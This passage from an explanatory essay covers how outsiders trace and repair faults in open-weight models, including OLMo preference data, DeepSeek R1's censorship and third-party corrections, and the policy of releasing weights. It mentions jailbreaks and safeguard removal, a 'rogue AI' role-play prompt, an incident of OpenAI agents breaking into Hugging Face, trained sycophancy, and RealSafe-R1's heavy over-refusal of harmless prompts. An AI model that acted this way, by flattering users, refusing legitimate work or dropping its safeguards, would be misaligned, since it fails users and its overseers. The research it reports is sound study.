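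The more serious limit is that someone has to choose the traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training text that teach a model the same seven false facts. Only one set made the model misbehave more widely. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact. On three of the facts, the "evil" direction gave a higher score to the set that didn't cause the wider misbehavior.

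### Tracing a lost refusal to its source

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, extended persona vectors to behaviours that nobody had named in advance. In its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from just before and just after preference training with DPO. Both refused plainly harmful requests, but the later checkpoint often complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

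To find out why, the researchers had another language model, Grok 4, write 150 requests of this kind, and collected a reply to each from both checkpoints. They ran both replies through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted its activity on the refusal from its activity on the compliant reply. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they then subtracted the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

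In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with the request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests were for crude or sexual comedy, and one was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Most people would consider these much less serious than spreading lies about a competitor, but the model seems to have learned from them to comply more broadly.

A ranking only suggests a cause, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the preference training. They tested the results on 120 real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

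| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None on tests of mathematics and following instructions |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% | A small loss in mathematics |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% | None in mathematics |

Once the direction was known, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for a language model that judged every pair and $320 for a method based on the network's gradients. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed a small number of pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs also discards 8% of the dataset, and many of those pairs may have been harmless.

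The best result came from dropping whole sources. A feedback project could try the same thing with suspicious groups of accounts.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Xiao and Aranguri started from a fault they had already seen. Goodfire's later paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), tries to predict such faults before training. It studies Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Ai2 presented the work in September 2026 as a demonstration of what a fully open model makes possible.

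Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activity using a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as an apology or a table. The stock here had about 65,000 features, with roughly 128 active on each token. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They grouped features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters, each standing for a broader concept such as refusing.
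2. They ran both replies in every preference pair through the model and recorded the active features.
3. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in the two replies, ignoring which reply was preferred.
4. Within each group, they measured whether a concept appeared more often in the preferred replies or the rejected ones.

For one pair and one cluster of n features, the measure is

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}(c_g - r_g)$$

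where c_g is 1 if feature g is active on more than 1% of the preferred reply's tokens and 0 otherwise, and r_g is the same for the rejected reply. The prediction for a group is its average u minus the average u of all other pairs. The subtraction matters because preferred replies may be longer in general, which would make almost any feature look preferred.

In an invented example, a cluster has four features linked to refusing. The preferred reply complies with a request for a crime story and activates one of them. The rejected reply declines and activates the same feature and two others. The differences are 0, −1, −1 and 0, so u is −0.5. If u averages −0.4 across pairs about crime stories and −0.1 elsewhere, the result is −0.3, and the prediction is that training will make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime stories.

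Bhalla and colleagues compared such predictions with the actual changes in a model's replies. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). For changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, perhaps because some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Instead of an Olmo model, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, which they had tuned on Olmo's data. The prompts also came from Dolci, so the results don't show how well the method predicts replies to other people's questions.

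The method found several faults that a developer would be unlikely to test for. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the last column gives the best result from the fixes the researchers tried.

| Behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B | Before preference training | After | After the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links in answers to 100 sensitive questions | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in answers to nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
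| Naming a benchmark from an anonymous description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Clichés from one odd genre of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The fan fiction was about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, but the physics result matters more for feedback tuning. In one pair, the preferred reply told a confused user that "your confusion is actually a sign that you're thinking deeply". General sycophancy scores barely changed because they were already high before preference training, as Yang and colleagues also found. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the new behavior.

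### The repair and what it cost

Preference training on Dolci also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, gives an example from the data. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a drug dealer. The preferred reply plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

Bhalla and colleagues tested two main repairs, using a direction for refusal that they had found by the subtraction method. The simpler one removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected reply looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. The other, reward shaping, kept every pair but added a term to the DPO loss:

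$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\Big)$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The scores s_w and s_l measure how much the preferred and rejected replies look like refusals, and λ is a negative number that sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose λ is −2 and the two replies' refusal scores differ by 1. Without the added term, every pair would have a gradient weight of σ(0) = 0.5 at the start of training. If the preferred reply complies and the rejected one refuses, the term is +2 and the weight falls to σ(−2) = 0.12. If the preferred reply is the refusal, the term is −2 and the weight rises to σ(2) = 0.88. Pairs that teach refusal therefore count about seven times as much as pairs that teach compliance.

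The table shows the results for two Olmo models. General ability is the average score on 17 tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

| Model and training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before preference training | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| After ordinary preference training | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| With 5% of the pairs removed | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
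| With reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B before preference training | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| After ordinary preference training | 14.3% | 100% | 69.8% |
| With 5% of the pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| With reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

The repairs lowered the larger model's general ability by about one point and didn't lower the smaller model's. With reward shaping, however, the smaller model failed to answer about a fifth of harmless requests, compared with 2% after ordinary preference training. Goodfire leaves this out when it describes the result as an improvement in both safety and performance. Removing pairs looks like the better choice for the smaller model, since it cut harmful replies by more than half and lowered performance on harmless requests by about five points. The smaller model's results may slightly overstate how well the methods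 work, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best. They tried only one setting of each method for the larger model.

Goodfire sells a product based on this research, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open models are useful. But Ai2 has published the preference pairs and the checkpoints, so a sceptic with enough computing power can repeat the experiment.

### When removing the examples doesn't help

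The other repairs were much less successful. To reduce invented links, Bhalla and colleagues removed all 9,732 pairs that their software flagged for a link in the preferred reply, but the number of invented links fell only from 412 to 354. Removing the fan-fiction pairs had almost no effect. The researchers found a much larger collection of similar stories in Olmo's instruction-tuning data, and suggest that preference training on other material had strengthened a tendency the model already had.

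*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested this kind of repair on instruction tuning. The researchers scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's training examples for their likely contribution to various behaviours, removed the top-scoring ones, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. Many behaviours appeared even when the model trained only on coding or only on reasoning examples, which suggests that no small set of examples was responsible. Refusal was the main exception, consistent with Goodfire's results, where refusals were also the easiest behaviour to repair.

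Researchers also study faults they have planted themselves, because they then know the right answer. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) warns that the results depend strongly on how the fault was planted. In one experiment, the researchers gave a small OLMo 2 model a habit of mentioning Italian food, either by altering about 1.2% of the original preference data or by tuning the finished model. The first method is closer to how a real fault arises, but it requires the original data and an intermediate checkpoint, so someone with only the final weights has to use the second.

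It's also uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest closed models. Effects varied even within the Olmo family, where ordinary preference training raised harmful replies by 1.2 percentage points in the smaller model and 5.3 in the larger. Closed models are more capable, and their developers train them on different, secret data. The methods probably transfer better than the numbers, since a closed developer could run the same analysis on its own preference data, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results.

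### Published conversations and privacy

Published chat logs let researchers study what people actually ask and find problems too rare to show up in a small test. Xu and colleagues released about 6.2 million messages from BlenderBot 3's public website. The chatbot gave inappropriate replies 0.6% of the time to ordinary users and 2.4% of the time to adversarial ones. A sample of 1,000 replies to ordinary users would therefore contain only about six inappropriate ones. Researchers can also use logs to study other models. Xiao and Aranguri, for example, took their test requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

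Releasing chat data puts the privacy of the people in the conversations at risk. Users whose chats appear in the BlenderBot 3 and WildChat collections agreed to share them, but a user may forget having agreed by the time they type something private months later. Users also can't consent for the other people they mention. For example, someone who asks how to support a sister with an eating disorder also shares the sister's medical information.

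Meta removed identifying details before publication, but this can't make a conversation fully anonymous. Software can find most names and phone numbers, but combinations of ordinary facts that identify one person are much harder to find. If a user mentions being the only vet in a small town and then describes a divorce, a neighbour could work out who wrote it.

Nobody can take back a published chat log either, and its contents can spread to other datasets and models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the training mix for Olmo 3 includes 302,406 instruction-tuning examples from WildChat, about 14% of the total, and another 30,248 for preference training. The paper then follows the same recipe to train its own models. If a WildChat user now asked for a conversation to be deleted, the maintainers could delete it from their copy, but not from other people's downloads, and they couldn't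 remove its influence from models already trained on it.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It uses OLMo 2 because that model's training data are published, including 17,703 reused WildChat prompts in the preference stage, so researchers can check the methods' answers. If these methods became reliable, people could check whether a company had trained on their private chats without permission. A stranger could also use them to confirm that a particular person's message was in a secret dataset.

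### Deep access without release

A developer can also let selected outsiders study its models and data without publishing either. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

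In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The work is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety training or their successors'.

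*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers say OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme doesn't meet this commitment, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to give them access.

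Assessors inside a company can see things that downloaded weights don't show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Most open-weight releases contain only the finished model, so outside researchers who test them face the same limit. A fully open release adds the earlier checkpoints, but it still doesn't show whether the developer monitors every internal use of its models or how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

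The drawback of studying models inside OpenAI is that other researchers can't check the work. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Goodfire's experiments on Olmo, look for mistakes and try a different repair. If Goodfire finds something similar inside OpenAI, readers will have to rely on Goodfire's report, which OpenAI may redact. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what kinds of evidence it couldn't examine.

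## Can outsiders correct a released model, and does the correction reach users?

Outsiders have been good at finding faults and making fixes, but much less successful at getting the fixes into use. Tracing a fault to its cause, as Goodfire did with Olmo's preference data, doesn't repair the copies that people already have. Someone still has to make a corrected version, which the developer may adopt or leave to circulate separately, and users have to install it.

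The most useful example is R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also trained Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1 and published them as smaller versions. By the end of April, outsiders had published at least three sets of corrections, one each from Perplexity, Microsoft, and researchers at the Chinese company RealAI and several universities.

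### Finding the faults

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful replies to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and presents some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is less critical. It rates the model's safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when a separate risk-control system is running. People who download the weights get the moderate level of safety unless they add their own filter.

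R1 also avoided political subjects that are sensitive in China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that set off this behaviour. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, found questions about them on Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write more. They removed prompts that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored.

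In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing. A test that counted only refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship. Private copies behaved the same way, so the censorship was in the weights as well as on DeepSeek's website.

Whether this is a fault depends on who is judging. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal "global censorship" if other leading models refuse too, and "local censorship" if only the model under study does. An older collection of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics is a poor test for local censorship in R1, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also rejected about 83% of them and many turned out to be requests for something harmful. Training R1 to answer the whole collection would have removed safeguards along with the censorship.

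But the definition depends on the models chosen for comparison, and here they were all American. If most leading models came from companies under Chinese rules, R1's stock answers would count as global and a frank American model would be the exception. Agreement between models shows what is normal in the industry, which may not be right. A stronger reason to fault R1's answers about Tiananmen Square is that they withhold facts that anyone outside China can look up. That reason doesn't help with disagreements over values, such as how freely a model should discuss drugs.

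### Making the fixes

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, trained R1 further to remove its censorship and called the result R1 1776. The model's documentation page, *R1 1776*, describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and the company reports no loss of ability in mathematics or reasoning.

Microsoft tried to fix both faults. It trained R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, and on 110,000 examples about safety and refusing. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the company's version and Perplexity's R1 1776 each unblocked 99.3% of 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, on subjects that R1 had blocked. (The word on the page is "blocked", evidently a mistake.) Microsoft's version also gave fewer harmful replies than either R1 or R1 1776 on a separate set of 320 harmful requests. R1 1776 did significantly worse than the other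 two on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, a loss that Perplexity hadn't reported.

Microsoft was testing its own product against a rival's, and it measured whether a model answered and how relevant the answer was, but not whether the answer was accurate. A model that replaced the Chinese government's account of an event with an invented one could still score well.

Some people removed or bypassed the censorship without this much training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a group that found and removed the parameters most closely associated with the censorship, which only slightly lowered the model's scores on standard tests. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the censorship in about 98% of their samples with a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's restrictions without changing its weights.

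In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on the smaller R1 models and only on harmful requests. They had noticed that R1 often mentions a danger in its reasoning and then helps anyway. When a user asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, R1's reasoning covered the legal risks, but its answer still gave tips. They therefore instructed R1 to refuse whenever its reasoning identified a clear risk, collected 15,000 of these refusals, and trained the smaller models to imitate them.

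The table shows how often each model, before and after this training, fully answered the prompts in XSTest, a set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The last column is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and truthfulness.

| Model size | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 52.5% → 9.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% | 37.6 → 37.4 |
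| 7 billion | 54.5% → 1.5% | 90.0% → 9.6% | 55.7 → 56.0 |
| 8 billion | 66.0% → 10.5% | 90.8% → 56.8% | 54.1 → 55.1 |
| 14 billion | 68.5% → 9.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| 32 billion | 69.0% → 15.5% | 94.0% → 79.2% | 69.7 → 70.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model went from answering nine in ten of XSTest's harmless prompts to answering one in ten, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of the increase in refusals as slight. Those prompts are deliberately written to resemble harmful ones, so the drop in everyday use is probably smaller. The increase may be due to the training data, because the researchers discarded every example that didn't end in a refusal. The models were therefore never trained on cases where the right response was to consider the risk and then help.

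The 32-billion-parameter model's average score for general ability rose only because it gained 7.6 points on the truthfulness test. Its average on the other four tests fell from 71.0 to 69.9, though most of that fall came from a 30-question mathematics exam and could be chance. The fix worked less well on harmful requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The model still fully answered 31.8% of those, down from 49.8%.

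### Getting the developer to adopt a fix

In ordinary open-source software, an outsider can send the maintainer a change of a few lines. The maintainer reads it, runs the tests and includes it in the next release. But nobody can read a change to a model's billions of weights, so the maintainer would have to test the whole model again. The change also wouldn't carry over to a newly trained version.

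Perplexity, Microsoft and RealAI each published their corrections to R1 as a separate model. DeepSeek was unlikely to adopt the political corrections, because it had trained R1 under constraints set by the Chinese state, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models*. DeepSeek then released a major update to R1, which brought the model back close to the best closed ones, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The corrections had been made to the old weights, so until somebody repeated the work on the new ones, users had to choose between DeepSeek's improvements and an outsider's corrections.

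Developers can adopt changes to training data more easily, since they can add or delete examples before the next training run. The company Together invited such changes for OpenChatKit, and Goodfire's repair to Olmo was also a change to training data. But outsiders can't suggest which examples to delete unless they can see the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

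### Getting users to install it

In the past month, R1 1776 had 57,030 downloads on Hugging Face and Microsoft's version had 284. RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* had 23 and its *RealSafe-R1-14B* had 13. DevQuasar's *deepseek-ai.DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF*, one of many unofficial compressed copies of the uncorrected 8-billion-parameter model, had 9,041, almost 400 times as many as the corrected model of the same size.

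These counts come from different, unknown dates, and RealAI had updated its collection only days before, so its models may have gained more users later. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a single copy can serve thousands of people or never run at all.

One partial explanation for this large gap is that people notice when a model dodges a question, and some will look for a version that doesn't, while few look for a model that refuses more. This can't explain the whole gap, because Microsoft's version fixed the same dodging as Perplexity's and was safer by Microsoft's measure. Perplexity published first, and publicity may have mattered more than quality.

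How much low uptake matters depends on whether a correction protects users themselves or other people. If a model invents drug doses, everyone who installs the fix is safer, so a fix that reaches half the users does roughly half the good. But would-be burglars have no reason to replace a model that helps them plan burglaries with one that refuses, so that fix could reach 95% of users and still miss almost everyone it was meant to stop.

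Companies that host open models could spread corrections faster. The full R1 is far too large for a home computer, so many people use it through a host, which can replace the model for all its customers at once if it chooses to. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hosts, no provider has offered Microsoft's version of R1 since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*.

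Customers may not want to switch to a corrected version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older versions of open-weight models still in use alongside newer ones on hosted services. A plausible reason is that customers had already tested their software with the old version and adjusted their prompts to it. The study is a snapshot, so it can't show how long customers take to switch.

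### Copies of copies

Hosts can be persuaded to adopt a correction, but nobody can push an update to a private copy, and Casper and colleagues point out that developers generally can't monitor such copies. Many users also don't get their copy from the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models, received 16.4% of the downloads, while DeepSeek received 9.6%. Users of a repackaged model get a correction only if the repackager converts the corrected version and the users notice it.

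The delays add up when a model is derived from another derived model. DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter R1 model by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, and DevQuasar then compressed the result. If Meta corrected a fault in Llama 3.1, DevQuasar's users would get the correction only after DeepSeek repeated its training on the corrected weights and DevQuasar compressed the new model. Either could decide that its step wasn't worth the trouble.

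Such chains are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lines of descent. Two models tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people often tune a model in similar ways. The study compared the models' descriptions and metadata, not their behaviour, but it gives some reason to doubt that we can learn much about a model's offspring from a safety test of the parent.

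Warnings about a model also fail to reach the applications and models built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracks models with a security flaw in their files that can let an attacker run code on the computer that loads them. One such model was used in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face and had 24 tuned descendants, but the warning appeared only on the original. Software can scan for this kind of flaw, but a habit of flattering users is much harder to scan for, so warnings about it would probably spread even less.

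Download counts for old models can exaggerate how many people still use them. Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023, but attribute them to outdated software that repeatedly fetches the same files. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model from Meta's OPT family for its own tests, without anyone chatting with it. BlenderBot 3's base model belongs to the same family.

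### Recall and refusal

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a better version and stop offering the old one, but existing copies would keep working. Removing a model from Hugging Face might not even stop new downloads. For instance, R1's weights are also listed on Academic Torrents as *DeepSeek-R1 model weights*, which users can download directly from one another.

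People who run their own copy of a model choose whether to update it, which prevents a recall but also protects them from a bad update. ChatGPT's users received the flattering GPT-4o whether they wanted it or not. People running their own model could have tried the new version and gone back to the old one if they disliked it.

Outsiders could also keep using a model that its developer wants to retire. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studies programs that depend on closed models and stop working the day the company shuts the model down. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and several others for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

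Researchers lose evidence when companies withdraw closed models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from the major companies. By June 2026, 34.3% of those papers included at least one model that no longer ran, so nobody could fully repeat the work. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which collects samples of AI writing, mostly leaves out open models because they can be archived whole. The original GPT-3 was not sampled in time, and the paper describes it as "probably lost forever".

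Being able to refuse updates helps careful users a good deal, but it helps people who want to keep a model's faults just as much.

### Who answers for a derivative?

RealSafe-R1-8B began as a Meta model. DeepSeek and then RealAI trained it further, and anyone may now host it. If it gives dangerous advice, it isn't obvious which developer or host is responsible.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model takes on those duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to reach any such threshold. The same rule spares small teams that repair a model or tune it for a local language from paperwork they couldn't manage. But it assigns duties by the size of a change,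 which is a bad guide to its danger.

Other rules may still apply to whoever uses the model. According to Gomes, a company that deploys a modified model is liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive if the product causes harm. He adds that liability gives businesses a reason to be careful but does little about people who misuse a model without selling anything.

Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. Sometimes it isn't clear which terms apply. DeepSeek published its Llama-based models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and Willison wasn't sure this was compatible with Meta's Llama licence. RealAI then released its corrected model under the MIT licence too, so the same doubt applies to it.

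Companies that distribute versions of a released model differ in how much responsibility they accept for it. In a summary of the training data for its version of R1, Microsoft (2025) names itself as the developer and gives a postal address. NVIDIA lets customers get one of the uncorrected models from its page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, which states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

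Derivatives would also complicate any rule based on where a model comes from. Origin matters to some extent, because R1's political training came with the weights and affected every private copy. But R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 are versions of R1 that American companies have altered to remove that training. Anyone applying a rule based on origin would have to decide whether these versions still count as Chinese, which wouldn't matter under a rule based on testing.

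### Should developers release weights they can't recall?

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that waiting for it would mean learning only after serious harm had been done.

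*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further and proposes that public regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Simple systems for learning would stay open, research systems would require registration as their capability rose, and nobody could freely download the most capable systems. The tier would depend on what a system can do, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its purpose and safety record. Whichever of these gave the strictest result would set the tier, so a modest model that could act for long periods without supervision would go into a high tier.

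The evidence on correction supports the main premise of the case for tiered access, because safety updates rarely reach derivatives and are least likely to reach the people they are meant to stop. But it counts against strict tiers in one respect. Outsiders could repair R1 because they had its weights, and under strict tiers only approved organisations could try. Perplexity might have obtained approval, but a small group with an unpopular idea of what needed correcting might not have.

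Toh and Jain also overestimate central control when they write that a provider can detect and revoke harmful tuning of a closed model. A provider can revoke only the tuning it notices, and OpenAI's tuning service accepted openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with conditional release, that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Evidence about the harm is also disputed. Toh and Jain note that the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later.

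Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, but they can look for faults beforehand without waiting for a regulator. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a few people or hosts the model itself, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. A project that learns from public feedback could do this easily because it already hosts its model and collects complaints. A few months of hosting would probably expose a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious within days of its full release. Hosting would reveal less about what people do once they can retrain the model, unless the developer also offered a tuning service during the trial.

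Gomes argues that restriction can make matters worse. Most countries lack the computing power to train advanced models, and open weights are their main way to avoid depending on a few foreign companies. If restrictions come without a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial channels and providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody can see what they do. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

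The smuggling example shows people evading controls on hardware, and the survey shows people evading employers' bans on public AI tools. Neither involves controls on weights. Gomes's argument is stronger for models that are already released. No new restriction will recall R1, and an American one would not stop a Chinese company from releasing R1's successor.

Gomes would instead put the controls in hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running, record large training runs, or limit unapproved ones. In principle this could reach private copies, which no software update can. But a chip would have to recognise a faulty model after somebody had tuned, compressed and renamed it. As Gomes acknowledges, older chips without these features will also stay in use for years. Compressed models already run on ordinary computers, and a limit on large training runs wouldn't prevent somebody from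 removing a model's safeguards. Gomes also accepts that such a system would have to protect civil liberties.

Casper and colleagues expect open releases to continue and want to make them less dangerous. They recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, testing how a model behaves after deliberate tampering, and developing better ways to trace derivatives. Some methods can already trace a model's ancestry from its weights alone. Hugging Face could use them to copy a warning from a faulty model to its derivatives, including those whose makers didn't name the parent.

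That would close the gap that *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* describes, at least for models people publish. It would do nothing for copies on private machines, and it would warn users about a flaw without fixing it. Harm from private copies has to be prevented before release. After that, the only option is to strengthen whatever the model might damage, which works better for some harms than for others. If a released model is good at breaking into software, the software's makers can fix the flaws it would exploit, but they have no equivalent fix for a person who trusts a flattering chatbot.
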